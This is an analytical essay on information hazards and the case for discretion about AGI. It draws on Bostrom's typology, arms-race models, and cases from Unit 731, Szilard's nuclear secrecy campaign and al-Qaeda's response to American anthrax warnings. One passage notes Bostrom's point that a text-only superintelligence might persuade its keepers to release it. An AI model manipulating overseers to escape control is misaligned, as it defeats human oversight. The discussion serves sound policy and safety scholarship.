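# Information Hazards in Biosecurity and the Case for Discretion about AGI

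## Information hazards and the argument for saying little about AGI

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, if a laboratory publishes the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, a stranger may use it to make the virus. The idea has a long history in biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing outbreaks of disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Specialists there worry about publishing dangerous details, and some also worry that an official who says loudly and often that a weapon would be devastating may interest an enemy in it. They can point to a 1999 memo in which an al-Qaeda leader credited its enemies' warnings with drawing the group's attention to biological weapons.

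Some people who work on AI policy came to reason the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They thought governments would race each other to build AGI if they understood how much it might matter, so it was better to say little about it.

AGI has no agreed definition. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed defining it as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult, and testing for it with the task batteries that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition on the ground that human thinking is not general. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay on AI-safety activism, found people using the term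 for anything from a nearly omniscient machine to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right. The case for saying little concerns AI towards the upper end of that range, including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Biology and AI are both dual use, meaning they can be used for benefit or harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives healthcare and energy as examples of benefit, and biological and chemical weapons as examples of harm. Warnings are also dual use. The same warning about a germ may lead a health ministry to stockpile vaccine and a hostile group to start looking for the germ.

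### Six ways for information to do harm

The standard account is Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will do harm directly or help somebody else to do it. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had set out the same definitions in a 2009 draft written at the university's Future of Humanity Institute.

Bostrom's definition excludes false information, because its harms are obvious. It also excludes orders, so a dictator who proclaims an invasion does harm by speaking but does not create an information hazard. Nor does it count harm that someone rightly inflicts. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, only the criminal faces an information hazard.

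Bostrom then sorted the hazards into six modes by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when pointing to information adds risk, even though the information may already be public. If officials talk constantly about defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are more promising as weapons than explosives or chemicals.

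The remaining modes have less to do with weapons. A template hazard comes from giving others something to copy, as a bad role model does. A signaling hazard comes from what people reveal about themselves by their words and actions. For example, an academic who takes up a topic popular with crackpots may be mistaken for one. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can evoke states of mind that a dry one would not.

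Publicity about AGI is mostly an attention hazard. Bostrom wrote in the 2011 paper that AI might one day surpass biological intelligence and so become extremely powerful, and he cited books and articles going back to 1993. Any government could have looked this up, but publicity could convince senior officials that it was worth doing so.

### How a defender's worries help an attacker

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a fact can do damage even when the fact is already public, because it can narrow an adversary's search. There are an enormous number of ways to hurt people, and an adversary with limited time and money wants the one most likely to work. Defenders carry out much the same search when they look for their own worst vulnerabilities. If they then discuss their findings in public, they give the adversary a shortlist. Bostrom also drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the better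 defenders are at identifying their real weak points, the more useful their findings are to the adversary.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an adversary has a hundred possible methods, four of which would be devastating, and can investigate only five. If he picks at random, he has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. If defenders worry publicly about ten methods, including those four, and he picks his five at random from that list, the chance rises to about 98%, even though nobody has told him how to make anything.

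The same calculation shows where the reasoning can fail. An adversary who had already narrowed the hundred methods to the right ten learns nothing from the defenders' list. If the defenders list the wrong ten, an adversary who trusts them does worse than he would have without the list. And a shortlist is no use to someone who lacks the skill to carry out any of the methods on it. So the damage a warning does depends on what a particular adversary already knew and could do, which is a question for historians and intelligence analysts more than for philosophers.

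People cite Bostrom in favour of silence, but he also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often advertise it. An adversary who notices that his enemy is hiding something may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into understanding it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom called rather dull, but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Experts who visibly avoid a subject also risk drawing attention to it, though on a smaller scale.

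Bostrom's other caution is that his paper only catalogues ways in which information can do harm. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases "the best response is no response", because people may underinvest in knowledge even after counting its dangers, and because ignorance has dangers too. He also cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that insiders gain status from their access to secrets and therefore overrate the need for secrecy. Kantrowitz held that even a country that cared only about military strength would do better with openness, at least in peacetime. Bostrom did not choose between a more selective attitude to research and a firm commitment to free inquiry. Anyone who argues for a policy of silence can cite his paper for how information does harm, but still has to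 weigh those harms against the benefits.

### Enemies and the technology tree

Bostrom also classified information hazards by the kind of harm that results, and the two schemes overlap. When officials' talk about viruses draws an enemy's attention to them, attention is the means by which the information spreads, and the result is what Bostrom called an enemy hazard, the risk that information strengthens an enemy or potential enemy and makes it a greater threat.

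Bostrom's main example is military research. A country develops a new weapon, and its rival soon has one too, after watching the exercises, stealing the blueprints or simply learning that such a weapon is possible. "When hostilities erupt, we battle our own inventions," he wrote. Some inventions would hurt the inventor more than anyone. He suggested that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do.

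Bostrom granted that more research sometimes makes a country that is already far ahead in weapons technology safer. Such a country can accept that each discovery will leak and try to keep new ones coming. But if secrets leak faster as the gap grows, so that no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, faster research cannot widen the lead. It only speeds both countries up what Bostrom called the military technology tree, perhaps to a level where wars are much more destructive. A country with overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons might therefore be unwise to rush to build a fission bomb that its enemies could not otherwise have built for a long time.

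The outlook for the leader is worse if there is a limit to how good the weapons can get. Bostrom thought the hydrogen bomb might be close to that limit for deterrence. Once the leader reaches the limit, the follower catches up and the lead disappears. If the gap stays at one generation until then, a leader who doubles the pace of research halves the time until the lead disappears. Bostrom advised a leader who wants to stay ahead as long as possible to advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead.

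This closely resembles the worry about AGI. A person who persuades a leading government to pursue AGI, hoping to make that country safer, may mainly cause several countries to have it sooner. But the comparison holds only if rivals would otherwise have moved slowly, so Bostrom's reasoning won't reassure a leader whose rival is already moving fast.

The paper's "artificial intelligence hazard" is less relevant to publicity about AGI than its name suggests. Bostrom used the term for a danger posed by the machine itself, which comes more from its intelligence than from any equipment it controls at the start. A superintelligence that could communicate only by text might still persuade its human keepers to let it out. That danger would exist even if nobody had mentioned AGI to politicians. Publicity is relevant to a separate category, the development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge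 brings dangerous capabilities. Publicity about AGI matters here if it speeds up that progress.

The signaling hazard can also look like discretion, because both produce silence. An official or academic who privately expects AGI may say nothing for fear of looking like a crank, and an observer could easily mistake this for concern about arms races. Experts' silence about AGI is therefore poor evidence that they were being discreet. Bostrom treated silence of the reputational kind as a loss to society, since the most capable researchers may avoid an important subject to protect their reputations.

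### The argument for discretion

Discretion about AGI means choosing not to tell governments or the public how strategically important AGI may be. Various writers have supplied parts of the case for it. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. AGI could be decisive, in that whoever controlled it first could gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.
2. Governments do not yet see this.
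3. Telling them, or telling the public loudly enough for them to hear, would raise their interest.
4. That interest would lead them to race for AGI more than to regulate it.
5. Silence can delay their interest for long enough to be worth the cost.

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), by Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace, came closest to stating the full argument for saying little about AGI. The essay, which Campos posted under the name simeon_c on a forum for effective altruists, compared strategies for a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with strategies for one in which it arrives later. For the earlier arrival, they advised against publicising AGI risk among the general public. They were 60% confident that this advice suits early AGI better than late AGI, but that figure gives little indication of how likely silence is to be right.

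Most of this literature assumes that AGI could be decisive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a simple mathematical model on that assumption. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be very powerful, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. The paper works out the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own level of caution while the others keep theirs. It finds that extra teams and extra enmity between teams can raise the danger, especially if taking risks does more than skill to decide who wins. A government that joined the race would add a team, and probably enmity too.

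Others think the assumption is overblown. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" as an example of fears about AGI that it finds speculative. If the sceptics are right, the case for discretion loses much of its urgency but does not quite vanish, because governments might race for a prize that they wrongly believed in. (The hazard would then come from false information, and so fall outside Bostrom's definition.)

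The claim that governments have not noticed AGI depends more on timing than the others do. Campos and Ace said their advice held only while governments knew little about AGI. If officials were already discussing it, they wrote, talking about accidents would probably be a good strategy. By 2026 it was hard to describe the largest powers as unaware. Quaranto, in *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*, reports that in January the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a barely controlled race between two superpowers. Military AI is a wider subject than AGI, but a government that already wants to dominate military AI is unlikely to overlook AGI for long.

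Campos and Ace argue that warnings about AI can attract governments because it is difficult to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. An official can quickly grasp that AGI might win wars, but the reasons its makers might lose control of it take much longer to explain and are easier to doubt. Someone trying to encourage caution may therefore make the official want AGI more. In 2013, Brian Tomasik argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* that an arms race would make AGI more dangerous, but added that it might be unwise to popularise this point too openly, in case doing so sped up the race. He included this advice in the summary of a public essay, which suggests that it is hard to argue for such discretion without drawing attention to the point itself.

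The main question is whether governments would then race or regulate. Carl Shulman (2011) expected that states might embrace even obviously risky systems for competitive advantage, and that the powers most optimistic or careless about the risk would tend to take the lead. Landau-Taylor thought that if activists convinced the American government that AI was the key to the future, it would fund military development, as it had with every such technology for a hundred years. He saw no good reason to think AGI was near, so this view of governments evidently doesn't require sharing the activists' fears.

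In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from the same assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state that fell behind would have strong reason to attack before its rival finished, and the leading state would be rushing to build something it might not control. The beliefs that make the race attractive therefore also make it extremely dangerous for the racers. Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. Inspection and treaties could therefore help by building that trust.

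If they are right, publicity is a problem because it gives governments only part of the information, and the remedy may be to give them the rest. Bostrom made the general point that some hazards come from partial information and call for more of it. This is a good argument about rational states, but Shulman worried about states that are too optimistic to see the danger. One such state is enough to spoil the trust that the others need.

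The last premise, that silence gains useful time, depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it is a few years off, a short silence might cover most of the period that matters. If it is decades off, Campos and Ace expected governments to discover its power anyway, and thought it would then be better to publicise AGI while emphasising its risks. They also thought little would be lost by staying silent before 2030, because they saw a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects in so short a time. By "strong" they meant something like forcing laboratories to isolate their most advanced models during training. Silence also works only if nearly everyone keeps it. When many people can each speak alone, the person who most overrates the value of speaking tends to decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

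A rough formula shows how the premises fit together. Let *q* be the chance that governments would soon learn about AGI without any help, and *r* the chance that, once they know, they mainly regulate and do not race. Let *B* be the good that regulation would do and *H* the harm of a race. The value of speaking up is then about

(1 − *q*) × [*r* × *B* − (1 − *r*) × *H*].

If a race would do three times as much harm as regulation would do good, speaking is worthwhile only when governments are more than 75% likely to regulate. That standard is demanding, which explains why careful people could find silence attractive. But as *q* approaches one, the whole expression shrinks towards zero, and the only effect of silence is that governments hear about AGI from somebody else, perhaps somebody less interested in its dangers. Both *q* and *r* have to be estimated from how states have found out about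 powerful new weapons and responded to them, which they had been doing for decades before anyone worried about AGI.

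## State weapons programmes prompted by a rival's alarm or silence, 1925 to 1972

Japan's germ-warfare programme is a common example of a warning that backfired. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Japan learned from countries' public repudiation of germ weapons at Geneva in 1925 that Western powers thought such weapons useful, which inspired it to develop them and use them in the Second World War. They cite Seth Carus, a specialist in the history of biological weapons programmes.

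A government can learn from a public warning that a weapon is powerful, and from intelligence, whether spies' reports or guesswork, that a rival is building one. Intelligence can start a programme where a warning would not, because a government that thinks little of a weapon may still want it if an enemy has it. The Geneva story is about a public statement, but in most of the other cases from this period, governments acted on what they believed a rival was doing.

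### What Japan could have learned at Geneva

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, bans the wartime use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty did not stop anyone from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons. It also worked as a contract between its parties, so a country could reply in kind if another party broke it first. A government could therefore sign the Protocol and go on preparing for germ warfare. Japan signed in 1925 but ratified only in 1970, according to the French notice of ratification enclosed in a State Department letter of August 1970.

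Germ weapons had come up in international diplomacy before 1925. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, advisers to the American delegation listed the spreading of disease among the abhorrent methods of war. Later in 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the chief architects of the League of Nations, raised the prospect of "bacteriological attack" in a League commission, the earliest reference to it that Zanders found in the League's public records. Japan was one of the five main powers at the Washington conference and had a permanent seat on the League's Council, so its government could follow both discussions.

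In 1921 Cecil wanted the League to ask scientists to publish everything they discovered about poison gas, because he thought no country would use a weapon that every other country understood. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it could not think of any way to persuade scientists to do this. Cecil then asked for a small committee to tell the public what future wars might be like, without "giving information which might be utilised in undesirable ways". This second committee was to describe what the weapons would do, but not how to make them. In Bostrom's terms, Cecil was guarding against a data hazard while deliberately creating an attention hazard. He expected governments to respond by protecting their populations, which would make an attack less worthwhile.

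The committee consulted four bacteriologists, who, according to its 1924 report, struggled to see any military use for an epidemic that nobody could measure or confine. It would strike civilians, cross borders and perhaps outlast the war. The committee concluded that germ weapons could not paralyse an enemy's defences, but that science might yet make them formidable and that someone ought to monitor developments. The League never officially released the report.

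Poland raised the alarm the next year at Geneva, where the American proposal dealt only with gas. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski asked for germs to be included, and when the drafting committee left them out he protested in a speech on 8 June 1925. He said that a country could make germ weapons "more easily, more cheaply and with absolute secrecy" than chemical ones, and that a very small release could start epidemics among people, animals and plants. These were also reasons for a state to want germ weapons. Japan's delegate had spoken in the same committee three days earlier.

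But a listener would have learned little about what the Western great powers thought. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, replied that he had no instructions on bacteriological warfare, but he accepted the Polish amendment on the spot because he found such warfare revolting. If anyone in Tokyo concluded from the ban that Washington, London and Paris secretly prized germ weapons, he misread it, because Poland had pushed for the clause and the Americans had not prepared for it. The League's own experts had been doubtful about germ weapons a year before.

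### Whether the Protocol changed Japan's decision

The claim that the 1925 Geneva Protocol prompted Japan's biological weapons programme depends on what is reported about one man, Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded the programme and led Unit 731, its main research unit. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, reports that Ishii first became convinced of the need for biological weapons when countries signed the Protocol, but he introduces this with "It is said that" and cites no document. Tsuneishi has studied the unit for thirty years in archives on three continents, so his hedge deserves some weight. Popular retellings leave the hedge out. TheCollector's *Unit 731*, for example, states as fact that Ishii deduced the value of biological warfare from how much other countries feared and opposed it.

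Better evidence may never turn up, because the Japanese authorities destroyed military records after the surrender in 1945. The oldest official document that researchers have found about Unit 731 is a memo of 23 April 1936, almost eleven years after the Protocol, in which the chief of staff of Japan's army in Manchuria called for creating the unit.

Even if the story is true of Ishii, it doesn't explain why Japan started a weapons programme. In 1925 he was a junior officer working towards a doctorate in microbiology, with no power to start one. The army gave him a laboratory in 1932, after he had spent two years visiting research facilities in America and Europe. His first secret unit began experimenting on prisoners in 1933, and the army formally established Unit 731 in 1936. By then ultranationalist officers had come to dominate military policy, and Ishii belonged to some of their secret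 societies. Senior generals had become his patrons. The army had also seized Manchuria, where he could kill prisoners in his experiments out of sight of foreigners and most Japanese.

The programme seems to have depended on its patrons and on Manchuria, but it could easily have arisen without the Protocol. Ishii was an ambitious military microbiologist who already knew that germs kill people. He was also by all accounts very persuasive, and the Protocol could have helped him win over sceptical generals by letting him argue that the great powers feared germ weapons enough to ban them. It is plausible that he said this, but there is little reason to think the generals would have refused him otherwise.

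The programme's results also bear on the value of the supposed tip, because they showed that the bacteriologists of 1924 were largely right. The deadliest in a series of attacks on Chinese cities killed 106 people at Ningbo in October 1940. Tsuneishi judges it a military failure given the risk to the bombers. In February 1941 Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had once thought. During a campaign in 1942, Japanese troops entered an area that their own side had contaminated and suffered more than 10,000 casualties, including over 1,700 deaths.

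So if the diplomats at Geneva did draw Japan's attention to germ weapons, they drew it to a weapon that served Japan badly. A rival state that follows a bad lead wastes its effort, which ought to count in favour of the warning, but it can also do a great deal of harm while finding out that the weapon does not work. One tally that Tsuneishi compiled from American and Japanese records comes to 850 deaths in Japan's human experiments up to July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of about 3,000 for the main site by the end of the war.

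### Fear of a rival's germ weapons

In Europe, mutual suspicion was probably a stronger motive than anything said at Geneva. *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (1999), a history edited by Erhard Geissler and John Ellis van Courtland Moon, describes how growing knowledge of the way diseases spread led governments between the wars to fear that potential enemies were developing germ weapons. France, Britain and Germany all did some work on the subject, and each could justify it by pointing to what the others might be doing.

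In the League's debates, France and Belgium feared a German military revival, while Eastern European and Nordic members worried about Soviet Russia, which stood outside the League and had signed none of the agreements on gas. The same 1924 report that played down germ weapons warned that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could secretly develop new poisons and attack an unprotected population. Inspections could not rule this out. The League's military advisers had also argued in 1920 that gas research must continue so that countries could defend themselves against illegal use of gas. This was reasonable, but a neighbour could not easily tell whether such research was for defence.

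Public warnings probably made this worse indirectly. Every government could read Cecil's and Sosnkowski's speeches, so neither speech gave one country an advantage over another, but each government also knew that its enemies could read them. A French officer who agreed with the sceptical bacteriologists might still wonder whether his German counterpart did. A warning can therefore raise the demand for a weapon without persuading anybody that the weapon is good. How far this happened in Paris, London or Berlin is uncertain, because all three governments had other reasons to distrust each other.

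The American programme of the Second World War is a clearer case, in which a belief about a rival seems to have changed a government's decision, though the belief was about the wrong country. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* describes much of the American effort as a response to a perceived threat from Germany, although Japan was building its capability far more actively. In the spring of 1942 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill announced that they would use biological weapons only in retaliation, but both countries began to build up arsenals anyway. Such a promise requires having the weapons, and an enemy may reasonably doubt that they would be used only in retaliation.

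In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American offensive programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly kept a programme that Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) calls by far the largest ever. The common explanation is that Soviet leaders likewise did not believe Nixon, assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme, and expanded their own to match it.

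The dates are consistent with this explanation but are only weak evidence for it. Eukaryote Writes Blog puts the major Soviet expansion at "approximately 1970", which is too vague to show whether the decision came before or after Nixon's announcement. The programme was also about 45 years old by then, so Nixon cannot have given Moscow the idea for it. A leader who fully believed Nixon might have expanded the programme too, since a weapon becomes more valuable when the other side gives it up. Only records of what Soviet leaders thought at the time could show whether they disbelieved Nixon or saw an advantage in his decision.

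If disbelief was the reason, this failure differs from the one attributed to Geneva, because Nixon was reassuring his rival rather than warning of a danger. His statement was true, but the Soviets had no good way to check it. Silence would not obviously have helped, because Soviet officials would have gone on assuming that the Americans had a programme, which was true until 1969.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

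Nuclear physicists tried the opposite of Cecil's policy. Weart tells their story in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), drawing on their letters and later interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, began worrying in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

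Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for this. They thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and the versions he then had in mind were. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and they disliked secrecy on principle. Szilard had foreseen the difficulty, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Leo Szilard learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in New York in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

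A telegram from Paris then reached Columbia with the message that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, a French Nobel laureate, were secret, and a secretary opened it by mistake. Szilard concluded from the secrecy that Joliot must be working on fission. He was right, but partly by luck, since Weart found that Joliot had only just started such work and that the telegram may have been about something else.

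On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that these might sustain a chain reaction, and that this might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He said that physicists in New York were considering whether to withhold results and that he would send a cable if they agreed to, but he did not ask Joliot to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was also studying fission and asked a favour for a refugee colleague, but he did not mention secrecy.

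After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the plan. In March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. He still disagreed but said he would go along with the majority. Then the French paper arrived, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the most important figure, the average number of neutrons released per fission. He also thought that if the Americans stopped publishing, Joliot would have to stop too, because otherwise they would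 know his results and he would not know theirs.

Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, sent him the long-delayed telegram. Under the proposal, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would hold back printing, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to support it. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to try. By early April, the French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

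### Why Joliot published anyway

Joliot's group discussed the telegram at length. They were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but they had defensible reasons for refusing. They thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power was much closer. Weart considers this view entirely correct for the kind of bomb physicists then imagined. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of science and had little sympathy for secrecy.

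Their remaining reasons depended on what they expected others to do. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, and if somebody else published first, they might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear energy. As far as they knew, the pact was the idea of two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. They also doubted that papers passed privately among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

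This looks like the unilateralist's curse, in that one unwilling laboratory could decide the matter for everyone, but Joliot did not necessarily overrate the value of publishing. A physicist who wanted secrecy as much as Szilard did could have published for the same reasons if he expected the pact to fail. Fermi's friendly letter of 4 February probably damaged the campaign more than any disagreement over principle, because the French learned from it that they had a competitor and saw no sign that Fermi would hold back.

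Secrecy came more than a year later, and by 1940 physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete. Weart's list of the main discoveries behind the bomb shows that published work had made a chain reaction look possible by the end of March 1939, but that the findings of spring 1940 that led most directly to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki stayed unpublished. Szilard had failed to keep the general idea secret, but he helped to keep many of the details secret.

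Leo Szilard was willing to share what he knew with governments on his own side. In August 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be interested in one. This selective disclosure helped start the American government's work on uranium. As with germ weapons, people acted out of fear of a German programme, though Germany never came close to building a bomb.

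### Flyorov and the missing papers

Soviet physicists had read the open literature before it disappeared. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov wrote to the Soviet defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, about the need to organise work on military uses of atomic energy. His letter, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), began from the results of numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad. So at least one Soviet scientist had drawn the military conclusion from publications and put it to a senior member of the government before anyone in the Soviet Union attached much importance to the disappearance of such papers. The government did not start a bomb project for another nineteen months.

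Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, served as a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron during the Second World War. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he followed uranium research in his spare moments at the front and found that articles which had appeared regularly before the war had stopped. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the work because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee, and to Joseph Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's biography of Flyorov adds that he sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and turned to Stalin after Kurchatov failed to reply.

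Flyorov had a personal reason to notice the silence, since American physicists had not responded to his discovery. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. His remark comes indirectly, from a book by the American physicist Herbert York as quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, but it agrees with Flyorov's letters.

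This is a clear example of Bostrom's warning that suppressing information can draw attention to it. Flyorov had drawn the right conclusion from journals in a library. It is less clear whether he changed Stalin's mind. The decree that officially started the Soviet atomic project, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), is dated 28 September 1942, after his letters. But Soviet spies were also reporting on the secret Anglo-American project. The archive's summary of a later letter from Kurchatov cites both prodding by Stalin's own scientists and the intelligence reports as causes. Scientific Russia, a science news site, reports that the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

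The spies' reports were much stronger evidence than a gap in the journals. A gap might mean only that physicists had moved to radar work, whereas a spy could report that the project existed and roughly how large it was. Stalin would probably have started his programme at about the same time even if Flyorov had never noticed the gap. Flyorov's letters may have made the reports easier to believe, because officials who suspected a foreign deception could see that a Soviet physicist had independently reached the same conclusion.

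Even with both kinds of evidence, Stalin began only on a small scale in late 1942 and early 1943, while German armies were deep inside the country. Kurchatov knew from the intelligence how far ahead the work abroad was, and he found the support so inadequate that he pleaded for more with Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police.

The American physicists could have hidden their silence better. Flyorov noticed it because papers in the field had appeared frequently for a year and then stopped almost at once. The Americans might have kept publishing a few harmless papers on uranium, or replied to his. Szilard's 1935 proposal would have avoided the problem more simply, because there was then so little literature on chain reactions that a foreign reader would hardly have noticed its absence.

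## Al-Qaeda and the American bioterrorism warnings, 1995 to 2001

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had noticed a class of weapons, including germs, only because its enemy kept worrying about them in public. The next month he and the colleague started a programme to make some. This account rests on a document, whereas the similar story that the Geneva Protocol gave Japan the idea of germ weapons depends on what Shiro Ishii may have thought in 1925.

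This is probably the best available evidence that warning about a weapon can interest an enemy in it. But it is only one sentence in one message, and people have based a lot of argument on it.

### The computers from Kabul

The message became public because Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, needed a new computer and bought two second-hand ones in Kabul for $1,100. ArtsJournal (2004), drawing on his later article in *The Atlantic*, reports that a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of one, a desktop with nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997.

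The files look genuine. According to an early news report reposted on the Politech mailing list, they include a letter to Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Afghan commander killed by two men posing as journalists on 9 September 2001. Others are too mundane for a forger to have invented. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes one in which Zawahiri asks a subordinate to explain a $756 mobile-phone bill when the man had reported spending $300 on communications.

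Zawahiri's message about weapons is dated 15 April 1999 and addressed to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna printed a long extract in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri had read most of a book on the subject and listed the points that struck him. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, whereas al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply people could make them from easily available materials. He added that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones, that defence against them was very difficult, and that people often notice a germ attack only days later. He thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to begin, and he asked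 Atef to find some further reading.

His account is credible because he was writing privately to a colleague, with no public to impress and no motive for giving the Americans credit. He also helped start the programme, so he knew better than any outside analyst what had interested him in it.

On the other hand, he was trying to persuade Atef to spend money and effort, and citing the enemy's fear of a weapon would help make that case. His remark about the enemy was also an aside in a summary of a book. For both reasons, he may not have worded it precisely.

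Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, guesses that the book was a volume published in 1973 by a Swedish peace research institute. In December 2001, searchers near Kandahar found a collection of 11 books and 21 scientific papers on the subject, and nearly all the papers dated from the 1950s and 1960s. So the warnings don't seem to have supplied al-Qaeda with technical knowledge, which had been in libraries for decades. If Zawahiri's account is right, the warnings gave him a reason to read that material, which is what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard.

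### Cohen's bag of sugar

Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant. The person most often suggested is William Cohen, then the American Secretary of Defense. On 16 November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on an ABC News programme and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people in the city. Leitenberg calls this prediction greatly exaggerated.

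The link between Cohen and the message is an inference. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that "other information" indicated that Zawahiri was referring to this broadcast, but he cited only a personal communication and his own earlier book. Pita and Gunaratna, who cite him, wrote only that the enemy was "possibly" Cohen. They also mention a photograph, allegedly found in Afghanistan, of Cohen with the sugar. Such a photograph would show that someone there had noticed Cohen, but not who, or whether it was before April 1999.

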